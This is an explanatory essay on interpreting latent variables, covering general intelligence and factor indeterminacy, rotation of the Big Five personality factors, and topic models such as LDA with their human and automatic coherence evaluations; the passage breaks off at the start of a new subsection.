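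Some psychologists have looked for evidence outside test batteries. Tredoux reports that Hans Eysenck thought reaction times counted against Thomson's theory, while Arthur Jensen considered the theory too vague to refute directly. Tredoux adds that hard problems often have steps that depend on each other, so a person can't solve them merely by using more independent bonds. This is a good objection to the theory as an account of thinking, but it matters less to Shalizi's argument, which uses the model only as a counterexample. He says he doesn't mean it as a serious picture of how thought works.

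### The same tests, different scores

Suppose that Spearman was right after all, and that psychologists know the loadings exactly. They still can't work out anybody's g. The philosopher Kent Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, explains why. The best prediction of g from the tests, written ĝ, is a weighted sum of the scores. For a single factor, its variance is

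R² = S / (1 + S), where S = Σ λⱼ² / (1 − λⱼ²)

The four loadings in the example give S = 3.63 and R² = 0.78. But g has a variance of 1, so it must contain an extra part u, with a variance of 0.22, that has no correlation with any of the tests:

g = ĝ + u

The tests reveal nothing about u beyond its variance. If one version of u is acceptable, so is its opposite, which gives a second factor that satisfies the model equally well:

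g* = ĝ − u

The correlation of g and g* is the variance they share minus the variance on which they are opposed:

R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1 = 0.57

Louis Guttman published this formula for the lowest possible correlation between two such factors in 1955. For someone with ĝ = 0.6 and u = 0.4, g is 1.0 and g* is 0.2. On the usual IQ scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, these are scores of 115 and 103. The person's answers, the loadings and the fit of the model are the same in both cases.

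Testing more people doesn't remove the ambiguity, which remains even when the correlations are known perfectly. Spearman's model has five uncorrelated quantities, g and the four specific parts, and four test scores can't determine all five. According to Johnson, a linear model can either treat g as a common cause that accounts for all the correlations or determine everyone's g from the scores, but not both.

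Adding tests raises the minimum correlation slowly. It reaches 0.81 with ten tests that each have a loading of 0.7, and 0.95 with 41 such tests. Johnson warns that two acceptable factors could correlate negatively when R is below about 0.71, and he notes that many correlations in research on intelligence lie between 0.3 and 0.6. But R is calculated from a whole battery and is usually much higher than the correlation between two tests. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.3 have an R of 0.90 and a minimum correlation of 0.62, so negative correlations are mainly a risk for very short batteries.

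Adding tests can also make a factor harder to interpret. Johnson imagines four tests of rotating objects in the mind and a fifth in which people keep track of where they are on a walk through a town. The factor behind all five might still be the ability to rotate objects, or it might be a broader ability to reason about space. He doubts there is always a right answer. If there isn't, the fifth test reduces the uncertainty about people's scores but makes it less clear what the scores measure.

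In practice, psychologists report ĝ or something close to it, and Johnson complains that most of them ignore u. *The origin of factor scores* (2009) defends Thomson's approach to estimating such scores as basically sound. Johnson objects that good estimates do not remove the uncertainty. Researchers could report it using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution. In the example, it guarantees only that u is smaller than about 31 IQ points for at least 95% of people. If u followed a bell curve, the figure would be about 14 points. A symmetrical distribution of u might suggest that the ability is spread evenly around the average, and a skewed one might suggest that a few people have an exceptional amount of it, but the same test scores are compatible with both.

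*Indeterminacy problems and the interpretation of factor analysis results* (1978) distinguishes this problem from uncertainty about the loadings and the number of factors. A strong theory of the subject can partly overcome that uncertainty, but the indeterminacy of the factors themselves remains "a major stumbling-block". How serious it is depends on what g is supposed to be. If g is a real quantity, one candidate is correct and the others are mistakes, just as a person with type A blood has either one A variant or two, whether or not anyone knows which. If g is only whatever satisfies Spearman's equations, Guttman's result is more damaging, because many different variables satisfy them and "g" doesn't refer to a single one.

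### Agreement, prediction and heredity

Wendy Johnson and colleagues (2004) compared three test batteries that the same adults had taken and found that the general factors from the three correlated almost perfectly. This suggests that g is not a by-product of one psychologist's choice of tests. Tredoux notes that vocabulary questions and Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test with abstract patterns, both have high loadings on g even though they look very different. Spearman called this the "indifference of the indicator".

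This is good evidence that different batteries measure much the same thing, but it doesn't reveal whether that thing is a single cause. Treat the first two tests in the example as one battery and the last two as another, and let φ be the correlation of their factors. A correlation between tests from different batteries is then the product of their loadings and φ, so

φ² = (r₁₃ × r₂₄) / (r₁₂ × r₃₄) = 0.168 / 0.168 = 1

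Thomson's 1,000 abilities give the same correlations and therefore the same perfect agreement. Each battery takes a different sample of the abilities, but both measure their total. The agreement is also between the factors, not between people's estimated scores. If a psychologist estimated g separately from each pair of tests, the two sets of estimates would correlate at only 0.59.

Shalizi accepts that IQ predicts college grades, salaries and arrests to some extent, though he thinks people often exaggerate how well. But he argues that useful prediction doesn't require a single cause. He guesses that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would predict success in life even better, and nobody would think that score measured one underlying trait. The comparison slightly understates the case for g, because the parts of his invented score have less in common than two mental tests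 do, but he is right that a summary can predict well.

Tredoux cites a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence in adults, or 16% of the variance. He thinks this is too low to fit Thomson's theory, in which ability should increase in proportion to the number of bonds. His objection assumes that larger brains have proportionally more bonds, but Thomson refused to say what bonds were physically.

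Shalizi relies on a meta-analysis that attributes 34% of the variation in IQ to genetic differences whose effects add up, though other researchers have reported higher figures. He argues that no heritability figure could show that g is a single thing. Height has a heritability of about 0.8 and the level of triglycerides, a fat in the blood, about 0.5, so their sum would be heritable but meaningless. Likewise, if each of Thomson's small abilities had a heritability of 0.5, a general factor computed from the tests would have nearly the same heritability.

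It would be more informative to know whether changes to the brain affect abilities together or separately. Shalizi, following the philosopher Clark Glymour, points to studies of brain damage, which have revealed many specific connections between abilities, none of which researchers had predicted from factor analysis. These findings fit poorly with the idea that one quantity largely determines a person's mental abilities, although a common influence could exist alongside many specialised parts.

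### The charge of reification

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused psychologists of reification, or treating a mathematical abstraction as a thing inside people's heads. He argued, among other things, that rotating the factors can replace g with several separate abilities without changing how well the model fits the scores.

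Gould also called factor analysis "brutally empirical", but Kent Johnson thinks the opposite is true. An analyst who cared only about prediction would use only ĝ. Adding u makes predictions of the test scores worse, and the only reason to accept that is to keep g as a common cause of the scores. So users of factor analysis rely on an assumption about causes from the start. This answers Gould's description of the method but gives his main charge some support, because psychologists who assume a common cause to calculate g can't then cite the calculation as evidence for one.

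Tredoux doesn't see what is wrong with reification. If it is a mistake, he argues, Thomson made it more often than Spearman, because he proposed many mental bonds instead of one g. This is a fair reply to Thomson, who came to believe in his own model, but not to Shalizi, who doesn't claim that the 2,766 abilities exist. Treating a latent variable as real isn't wrong in general. Geneticists did so with the blood group genotype, but unlike Spearman, they had evidence against the main alternatives.

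In 1950 Thomson wrote that he would no longer disagree with Spearman's followers if they admitted that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. He allowed that g might still come to have "a very real existence", in the sense of being useful and influential in people's lives. According to Tredoux, he removed these concessions from the next edition of his book a year later.

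A cost-of-living index is useful in wage negotiations, but a rise in the index does not cause bread to become more expensive. Similarly, a school can use g to say that one pupil does better than another across a wide range of tests without choosing between Spearman's and Thomson's accounts. If the school says that the pupil did well on the vocabulary test because of high g, however, it assumes Spearman's account.

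Shalizi argues that factor analysis gives no evidence that g is real, though he doesn't claim to have proved that it is unreal. He compares the method to a clock stopped at twelve, which is no evidence that it is noon, even though it may be. An experiment would provide better evidence. Under Spearman's model, anything that changes g and leaves the specific parts alone should change the scores on all the tests in proportion to their loadings. If a course raised the score on only one test, it couldn't have worked through g. If it raised all the scores in the right proportions, Spearman's followers could count the result as support, but Thomson's followers could also explain it by saying that the course had improved every small ability a little.

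## The Big Five personality factors

Many psychologists now use the Big Five factors to describe differences in personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Researchers found them by collecting words for character, asking people to rate themselves and each other, and extracting factors from the ratings. Psychologists named the factors only after extracting them, whereas Spearman already had a familiar word for his. The names depend on where the axes are drawn, a choice that doesn't arise with a single factor.

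### From the dictionary to five names

The method relies on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people coin words for the differences between them that matter most. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an English dictionary and listed 17,953 words that describe people. They judged that about 4,500 of these named stable traits. That was still too many for rating a person, so in the 1940s Raymond Cattell grouped words with similar meanings and reduced the list to 35 variables. Researchers had therefore made many decisions about which words counted and which were synonyms before anyone computed a factor.

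Each person rates somebody on every word, for instance from 1 to 5. The researcher correlates the ratings across people and finds, say, that those who seem talkative also tend to seem sociable. Factor analysis accounts for the correlations with a few factors. Many researchers instead use principal components, which are weighted totals of the ratings that keep as much of their variance as possible. The researcher then rotates the factors or components, reads the words with the largest loadings on each, and chooses a name that fits those words.

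In 1961, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, who worked for the US Air Force, analysed ratings from eight samples and found five factors. Lewis Goldberg (1990) started from 1,431 adjectives in 75 clusters, applied ten procedures and obtained nearly the same five factors each time. The result therefore did not depend on any one procedure, although all ten used the same clusters.

Psychologists have agreed less about the names. Tupes and Christal called the fifth factor "culture", Goldberg called it "intellect", and Paul Costa and Robert McCrae called their version "openness to experience". These names aren't synonyms, since someone who is quick at puzzles but dislikes unfamiliar food and music has plenty of intellect but little openness.

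### The rotation problem

With several factors, the model is x = Λz + e, where Λ is the table of loadings. Let R be any rotation, which means that RᵀR = RRᵀ = I, the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Then

x = Λz + e = (ΛRᵀ)(Rz) + e

Var(Rz) = R Var(z) Rᵀ = RRᵀ = I

The first line shows that new factors Rz with new loadings ΛRᵀ give exactly the same ratings. The second shows that the new factors, like the old ones, are uncorrelated and have variance 1. *Interpreting Latent Variables in Factor Models via Convex Optimization* (Taeb and Chandrasekaran, 2018) uses a more general version in which any invertible matrix can replace R, so the new factors may correlate. The correlations among the ratings can determine the plane in which two axes lie, or the equivalent space for five, but not the axes themselves.

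Suppose that "talkative" and a second adjective each have a loading of 0.8 on one factor and 0 on another, while "kind" and a fourth adjective have the reverse. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives all four adjectives loadings of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, in absolute value on both factors.

| Adjective | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1 after the turn | Factor 2 after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
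| Talkative | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Sociable | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Kind | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Helpful | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The correlation between two adjectives is found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. Before the rotation, "talkative" and "sociable" have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. After it, each of the two factors contributes 0.28, so the correlation is still 0.56. "Talkative" and "kind" have a correlation of zero before the rotation and also after it, when the two contributions, 0.32 and −0.32, cancel.

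A psychologist would probably name the original axes extraversion and agreeableness. After the axes are rotated, people high on the first factor are talkative, sociable, kind and helpful, so "good company" would suit it. People high on the second are kind and helpful but quiet, so a psychologist might call it "gentle reserve". Both pairs of names make sense, so being able to name a factor is weak evidence that the axes are in the right place.

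Psychologists have had real disputes of this kind. Hans Eysenck described personality partly in terms of extraversion and neuroticism. Jeffrey Gray proposed turning these axes to obtain anxiety and impulsivity, because he thought that the new ones corresponded to separate systems in the brain. Gray's reason came from outside the correlations, as it had to. (Even if everyone agreed on the axes, the ratings would not determine a person's exact scores, for the reason that Guttman gave in the case of g.)

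### Choosing axes by rule

In the 1930s Thurstone proposed a rule he called simple structure for choosing between rotations. As Preacher and MacCallum (2003) explain in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, each factor should have high loadings for its own distinct set of observables and low loadings for the rest. The original axes in the example meet this standard perfectly, with four of their eight loadings equal to zero, while the turned axes have no zero loadings.

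Thurstone's 1947 textbook gives five more detailed conditions, which Rohe and Zeng (2020) quote in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. For example, every observable should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and for any pair of factors, few observables should have sizeable loadings on both. If the conditions hold, a plot of one factor's loadings against another's shows two streaks of points running out from the origin, and the axes should follow the streaks. Thurstone placed the axes by hand and wrote that he never interpreted a result without first inspecting these diagrams. He thought a plot with points scattered evenly inside a circle would be unconvincing "no matter where the axes are drawn", unless some interpretation seemed right.

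Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, does the job by computer. In the simplest case it chooses the rotation that makes the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings as large as possible. To see why this favours zeros, take one observable with loadings a and b, scaled so that a² + b² = 1. Then

a⁴ + b⁴ = (a² + b²)² − 2a²b² = 1 − 2a²b²

which is largest when either a or b is zero. For the four adjectives, the sum is 1.30 with the original axes and 0.65 after the turn, so varimax would choose the original axes.

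Varimax keeps the axes at right angles, so the factors remain uncorrelated. Wilson and Worcester (1939), in *Note on Factor Analysis*, had already objected to this assumption, though their main target was Harold Hotelling's method of principal components rather than Thurstone's method. They considered a batch of bricks that differ in three dimensions. An orthogonal rotation can recover the dimensions if they are uncorrelated in the batch, but not if the manufacturer tends to make long bricks wide as well, because length and width are then correlated and the factors are not. Length is the same property in both batches, so whether the method finds it depends partly on how the dimensions are correlated in the batch.

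Wilson and Worcester pointed out that physicists don't require separate quantities to be uncorrelated in every collection of objects. A psychologist who does require this assumes, before looking at any data, that no two real traits are correlated. Researchers can avoid this assumption with an oblique rotation, which lets the factors correlate. But an oblique rotation allows more positions for the axes, so the choice depends even more on the rule used to make it.

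### When the data have natural axes

The rotation problem is worst when the factors follow normal distributions, or bell curves. Two independent normal factors with equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same from every angle. Maxwell proved in 1860 that no other independent variables have this property. Rohe and Zeng use his theorem to argue that statisticians have been too pessimistic about rotation for most of a century. If the factors are independent but not normal, the cloud looks different from different angles, and its shape can reveal where the axes belong.

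Rohe and Zeng's main condition is that every factor has a kurtosis above 3. They prove that if the factors are also independent, varimax recovers them from unlimited data, apart from their order and signs. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and usually higher for distributions with more extreme values. For example, a factor that is 0 for 90% of cases, 1 for 5% and −1 for 5% has a variance of 0.1 and an average fourth power of 0.1, so its kurtosis is 0.1 / 0.1² = 10. Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable that is zero in more than five-sixths of cases, but not in all, has a kurtosis above 3. So when Thurstone looked for zeros and streaks, he was unknowingly checking whether the axes could be found.

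Rohe and Zeng's revised version (2022) applies the method to citations among 22,688 academic journals, and the resulting factors correspond to academic disciplines. These data suit the method because most journals have almost no connection to any given discipline. Personality data suit it less well, because most people are moderately extraverted and scores on personality scales often come close to a bell curve. Scores on different traits also usually correlate, which conflicts with the assumption of independence.

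Varimax may not recover factors that are only slightly non-normal. In *Seconder of the vote of thanks to Rohe & Zeng*, Pensky (2023) simulated data with two factors and no noise. With a kurtosis of 9, the typical error in the recovered factors fell from 0.17 to 0.08 standard deviations as the number of cases rose from 100 to 500. With a kurtosis of 3.25, it fell only from 0.34 to 0.30. Randomly placed axes would give an average error of about 0.39, so varimax did little better than guessing at this kurtosis. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022), another comment on *Vintage Factor Analysis*, gives a formula for a sample size that guarantees recovery. Part of the formula grows with 1/(κ − 3)², where κ is the kurtosis, so reducing the kurtosis from 4 to 3.1 can multiply that sample size by as much as 100. It is unclear whether a smaller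 sample would be enough.

Rohe and Zeng's argument can also apply to the loadings. If each adjective reflects only one or two traits, the streaks in the table of loadings can locate the axes even when people's scores are normally distributed. But the streaks depend on which adjectives the researcher includes. Hofstee, de Raad and Goldberg (1992) found that many trait words are blends of two of the five factors. "Friendly", for example, suggests both extraversion and agreeableness. A list with enough words like "friendly", and enough words for people who are kind but quiet, would have streaks along the turned axes in the example.

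Shalizi, whom Rohe and Zeng cite as a defender of the traditional view, replies in *Factor Models in Statistics*. He accepts that if most cases depart from the origin along only one or a few axes, it is reasonable to prefer those axes, though he sees no reason why they should be at right angles. But he thinks someone who chose other axes "would still not be wrong", and would only need a more complicated description of the same distribution. One could even use curved coordinates, and this freedom causes more trouble with neural networks.

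Shalizi is right about descriptions, but the choice of axes matters more if the factors are supposed to be causes. Suppose that extraversion and agreeableness are separate causes and that a drug raises only extraversion. Someone who uses the turned axes can correctly describe the result as a rise in good company and a fall in gentle reserve, but would be wrong to conclude that the drug affected two causes. The shape of the cloud supports one pair of axes over the other only if we assume that separate causes vary independently, which Wilson and Worcester doubted.

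### Boxes and blocks of metal

Researchers can test rotation on objects whose true variables they already know. Thurstone did this with boxes, using measurements that all depended on three dimensions, and recovered those dimensions. Preacher and MacCallum note that he let the factors correlate because a tall box is more likely than a short one to be thick and wide.

The marketing researcher J. Scott Armstrong (1967) reported a less encouraging test in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*. He told it as a story about an analyst, Tom Swift, whose company receives 63 rectangular blocks of unfamiliar metals. Tom's staff take 11 measurements of each block. Six of them, such as volume and weight, can be calculated from the other five (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound).

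Tom knows no geometry or metallurgy. He computes principal components, uses a common rule of thumb to keep three, and rotates them while keeping them uncorrelated. These three account for 90.7% of the variance. One has high loadings for density and cost, so he names it "intensity". Another has a loading of −0.95 for length, so he names it "shortness". The third combines thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight and total edge length, and he settles on "compactness" after some difficulty. When he adds nine more properties, including hardness and melting point, he gets five factors and names them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

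Armstrong thought that published research contained similar results. He cited a study in which Cattell analysed 72 variables for 69 national cultures and named 12 factors, among them "enlightened affluence" and "bourgeois philistinism". Armstrong objected that an analyst without a prior theory can't tell a good result from a bad one. Tom got a better result when he kept four components, three of which matched thickness, length and width, but he had no reason to prefer it.

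Preacher and MacCallum replied that Tom had used the method badly by choosing principal components instead of factor analysis, using a poor rule for how many factors to keep, and forcing the factors to be uncorrelated. Armstrong had generated the blocks so that length was never less than width and width never less than thickness, which made the dimensions correlate. Preacher and MacCallum applied two other methods for choosing the number of factors to a reconstruction of the data, and both indicated four. After an oblique rotation, thickness, width and length each loaded above 1 on a separate factor, which is possible when factors correlate, and no higher than 0.12 in absolute value on any other.

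This is a clear improvement, but Preacher and MacCallum knew what the answer should look like. They also objected that factor analysis assumes the measurements are linear functions of the dimensions, when volume and several others aren't. Shalizi finds this objection unfair, because someone using factor analysis to discover things can't know in advance that the relationships are linear. He adds that such a person couldn't know which rotation groups related quantities together either. Naming the factors was also unusually easy, since the true variables were among the measurements. Width had a loading of 1.02 on one factor, so that factor could be identified as width, whereas no adjective is known to be a pure measure of a personality trait.

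Even the improved analysis left density and cost on a single factor. The blocks were made of only nine metals, and gold was both the densest and the most expensive. If the shipment had contained more lead, which is dense and cheap, and less gold, the two properties might have fallen on separate factors. Wilson and Worcester's warning about bricks applies here too, because the factors depend on which objects happened to be in the basement.

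### Where the five factors recur

A factor that reflects only the particular people and words studied should disappear when those change. The largest studies suggest that the five factors appear in different groups of people. In 2005 McCrae, Antonio Terracciano and colleagues reported on 11,985 students in 50 cultures, who each rated someone they knew well on 240 questions. The American pattern of factors was clear in most of the cultures and recognisable in all of them. But the students answered translations of a questionnaire designed to measure five factors, and students in different countries may have more in common with each other than with their neighbours.

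Starting again from each language's own dictionary is a harder test. Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues (2004) compared such studies in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish, and argued that six factors recur. The additional factor, honesty-humility, contrasts sincere and modest people with sly and greedy ones. The six-factor model also moves some of the other axes, so that irritability, which usually belongs to neuroticism in the Big Five, counts as low agreeableness. Boele de Raad and colleagues (2010) compared 14 sets of trait words from different languages and concluded that only three factors were fully replicable, roughly extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

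Michael Gurven and colleagues (2013), in *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, tested people who differ much more from American students. The Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon live by foraging and small-scale farming, and many of them can't read. The researchers gave 632 adults a translated questionnaire with 44 questions. Answers to questions about the same trait correlated only weakly, and the five factors did not appear, even when the researchers rotated the Tsimane factors to match American ones as closely as possible. A second sample of 430 people, who rated their spouses, gave similar results.

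The Tsimane answers instead suggested two main factors, one combining helpfulness and sociability and the other industriousness. Gurven and colleagues suggested that people in small societies, who have few occupations to choose from, may have less reason to specialise in the ways the Big Five describe. Translation problems could also have hidden the usual factors. When the researchers removed reverse-worded questions, which may have confused people, factors resembling extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness emerged, but the five-factor model still fitted poorly. It fitted no better among people who had more schooling or spoke Spanish, so unfamiliarity with questionnaires is probably not the whole explanation.

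### Causes, totals or networks

McCrae and colleagues have described the five factors as "biologically based psychological tendencies" that affect what people do. Borsboom (2006) objects in *The Attack of the Psychometricians* that researchers often find the factors by computing principal components, which can't cause people's questionnaire answers because they are only weighted sums of those answers. To test whether a trait causes the answers, a researcher has to fit a model in which it does, such as a confirmatory factor model.

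When McCrae and colleagues tested the five-factor model with confirmatory factor analysis in 1996, it did not fit, although designers had built the questionnaires around the five components. They concluded that the poor fit revealed serious problems with confirmatory factor analysis. Borsboom thought it revealed a problem with how psychologists interpret components.

Neither conclusion quite follows. Confirmatory models usually require most loadings to be exactly zero, so that each question reflects one trait. Shalizi explains that each zero amounts to an equation that the correlations must satisfy, whichever axes one uses. A poor fit therefore shows that some of these equations are false. This counts against the claim that each question reflects only one of five traits, but not against the view that five traits affect many questions slightly. Borsboom's more basic point still holds, because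 the components alone were never evidence of causes.

Taeb and Chandrasekaran call the latent variables in a factor model mathematical abstractions without any interpretation of their own. To interpret them, they propose measuring additional quantities that might be related to the factors. Their method splits the variation that the factors explain into a part that the new measurements account for and a remainder. It works with the whole space that the factors span, so researchers don't need to choose a rotation first. For example, if a psychologist recorded how many hours people spent with others, the method could show how much of the shared variation in their self-ratings is related to those hours. That would give the factors some meaning beyond adjectives, although it would not show whether the factors or the behavior came first.

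Another possibility is that the behaviours cause each other. Angélique Cramer and colleagues (2012) proposed that a trait word such as "extraversion" names a network of closely linked feelings, thoughts and actions. People who like company go to more parties, where they make friends, who invite them to more parties. Liking company, going to parties and having many friends then correlate without a common cause, much as abilities do in the mutualism theory of intelligence.

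The two views lead to different predictions when a person's circumstances change. Suppose a sociable woman takes a job at a remote weather station, where she can't go to parties. If extraversion is a common cause, missing parties should not by itself affect how much she likes company. If the behaviours form a network, she may lose touch with friends and gradually come to like company less. Ratings collected once can't distinguish these possibilities, but repeated observations of the same people might.

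### Factors in words and in language models

An older worry is that the five factors reflect how people use personality words rather than how people differ. In 1966 Frank Passini and Warren Norman asked students who had just met to rate each other, and found much the same five factors as among people who knew each other well. The students can't have observed whether a stranger was conscientious. They presumably assumed that someone who looked tidy would also be responsible and thorough, because these words go together. But shared assumptions about words can't be the whole explanation, because people's self-ratings agree to some extent with ratings their friends make separately.

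Language models offer a new way to study the role of words, because they learn how people use adjectives from text alone. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Andrew Cutler and David Condon (2022) used a language model to calculate the similarities between 435 adjectives, then extracted factors from them. Before rotation, the first three factors resembled those from human ratings of the same words, with coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently. The resemblance could mean that much of the structure lies in how people talk about each other, or that their talk accurately reflects which traits go together. Text alone can't settle which explanation is right.

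Other researchers have given personality questionnaires to the models themselves. Greg Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) found that when they instructed larger models to answer as various invented characters, the scores from two different Big Five questionnaires agreed well. Tom Sühr and colleagues (2023) were more sceptical. The models they tested often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, such as being extraverted and being introverted. When they varied the characters the models were told to play, the answers did not separate into five factors as human answers do. Adding up a model's answers would still produce a score for extraversion, because the scoring key gives one for any set of answers.

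## Topics found in collections of text

Psychologists found the Big Five by choosing a list of adjectives and asking people to rate each other on them. A topic model needs only a collection of documents and a number of topics. It finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and an analyst reads each group and names it. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of researchers using such topics to study how donations affect what politicians talk about. If politicians who receive money from a drug company talk more about a certain topic, it matters whether that topic is healthcare or medical research, but either name might look reasonable.

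### How the model works

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. A topic in LDA is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. The documents share one set of topics but contain them in different proportions. LDA treats each document as if someone had produced it in three steps:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions that add up to 1. The result might be 70% topic 1 and 30% topic 2.
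2. For each word, draw a topic, using those proportions as the probabilities.
3. Draw the word itself from that topic's distribution, φ.

The probability that a given word in the document is w is therefore

p(w) = Σ θₖ φₖ(w), summed over the topics k

People don't write this way, and the model ignores word order, so it is certainly mis-specified. A computer can fit the model by first giving every word in the collection a random topic. It then redraws the topic of each word in turn, favouring topics that are already common in the document and already contain many copies of that word. After many passes, words that occur together mostly share a topic.

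Suppose a newspaper prints three articles, each with 20 words once we ignore very common ones such as "the".

| Word | Article A | Article B | Article C |
|---|---|---|---|
| racket | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| serve | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| court | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| judge | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| appeal | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Ignoring small adjustments due to the Dirichlet distribution, the best fit with two topics gives "racket" and "serve" a probability of 0.4 each and "court" 0.2 in topic 1. In topic 2, "court" has a probability of 0.4, and "judge" and "appeal" have 0.3 each. Article A is all topic 1, article B is all topic 2, and article C is half of each. The model predicts that "court" makes up 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 of article C, which matches the 6 words in 20. By Bayes' rule, each "court" in article C has a probability of 0.1 / 0.3, or one third, of belonging to topic 1.

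Only this pair of topics, in either order, reproduces these counts exactly. Probabilities, unlike factor loadings, can't be negative, which rules out the rotations that are a problem for the Big Five. But if every article mixed the two topics, other pairs would fit equally well.

The output contains numbers and words but no names for the topics, and the words alone may not show what a topic is about. Most people would label topic 1 "tennis" and topic 2 "law", but "court", "judge" and "appeal" might also be frequent in articles about disputed line calls. Someone has to read article B to find out whether topic 2 is about law or is also about tennis.

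Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues noted in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) that most papers on topic models either offered a few sample topics as evidence of meaning or simply asserted it. In slides about the work, they reproduced one example, a table in which Hall, Jurafsky and Manning had named 43 topics from research on computational linguistics. "Speech Recognition" is an obvious name for a list that begins "speech recognition word system". Another list, "de le des les en une est du par pour", is named "French Function", and its words share a language rather than a subject. Hall and his co-authors had also seeded a few of the topics by hand, so those did not come entirely from the model.

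### Spotting the intruder

To measure whether topics mean anything to people, Chang and colleagues compared three models that differ mainly in what they assume about a document's topic proportions. An older model, probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), assumes nothing and estimates each document's proportions separately. LDA draws them from a Dirichlet distribution. The correlated topic model allows some topics to appear together more often than others. The researchers fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. They removed proper nouns because early trials had required too much general knowledge from the judges. Eight judges, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, completed each task.

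In the first task, word intrusion, a judge sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, and the judge has to pick it out. The intruder is easy to find in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the topic is meaningless, judges can only guess, and about one in six will be right. The topic's score is the proportion of judges who find the intruder.

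In the second task, topic intrusion, a judge reads the title and opening sentences of an article and sees four topics, each represented by eight words. Three are the article's largest topics according to the model, and the fourth is a minor one. The score for each judge is

log(θ of the true intruder / θ of the topic chosen)

A correct answer scores 0. If the true intruder makes up 1% of the article and the judge picks a topic that makes up 20%, the score is log(0.01 / 0.20) = −3.0.

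Judges reliably spotted the intruder in some topics, such as "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting". In another topic, the five most probable words were "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", and seven of the eight judges mistook "taxis" for the intruder. In the second task, the judges' choices matched the model's topic assignments for the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but not for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

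Chang and colleagues also held back a fifth of the documents and measured how well each model predicted the words in them. The table gives the average log probability per word, with the best figure in each row in bold.

| Collection | Topics | LDA | Correlated | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | **−7.321** | −7.334 | −7.338 |
| | 100 | −7.276 | **−7.265** | −7.283 |
| | 150 | −7.248 | −7.247 | **−7.238** |
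| Wikipedia | 50 | **−7.526** | −7.533 | −7.538 |
| | 100 | −7.463 | **−7.439** | −7.475 |
| | 150 | −7.427 | **−7.387** | −7.436 |

The correlated topic model predicted best in three of the six comparisons. It was best in five on a second measure, based on how highly each model ranked the words that actually appeared. But its topics did worst in the tests with human judges, while LDA's topics usually did best at word intrusion. Models with more topics predicted better, but people found the intruder less often.

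The predictive differences are small. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, the correlated model gave unseen words a probability about 4% higher than LDA did. The people judging its topics may also have had a harder task. Chang and colleagues point out that an intruder could come from a topic closely related to the one on display, and the correlated model is built to find related topics. Any model with many topics may have the same problem. If it splits sport into tennis, golf and cricket, for example, "wicket" could be the intruder among golfing words. The experiment shows convincingly that predictive fit can't replace human judgement, but it is weaker evidence that improving the predictions makes the topics less meaningful.

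### Scores that replaced the judges

Hiring judges is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula that would give similar answers. The most popular is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two words a and b it is

NPMI = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / (−log p(a, b))

where p(a, b) is how often both words occur within a short stretch of text, usually ten words, in some large reference collection. Suppose each word occurs in 1% of these stretches and both occur together in 0.5%. If they were independent they would meet in only 0.01%, so the top of the fraction is log 50 = 3.91, the bottom is 5.30, and the score is 0.74. Independent words score 0 and inseparable ones score 1. A topic's coherence is the average over all pairs of its leading words.

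Lau and colleagues reported in 2014 that automated coherence scores correlated with human judgements, and developers largely stopped asking people to judge topics. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that introduced neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics, and none systematically tested the claim with human judges. The scores depend on the reference collection used to calculate them, but three-quarters of the papers didn't clearly state which one they used.

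Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, using at least 15 judges per topic. D-VAE, one of the neural models, scored clearly highest on NPMI. The judges did better at word intrusion with D-VAE's topics, but they gave LDA's topics higher ratings, on a scale from 1 to 3, for how closely the words were related. The correlations between automatic scores and human judgements ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the reference collection. Even the best automatic measure indicated that one set of topics was better than another in about a fifth of the cases where people saw no real difference.

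Individual topics from the *New York Times* show how the measures come apart.

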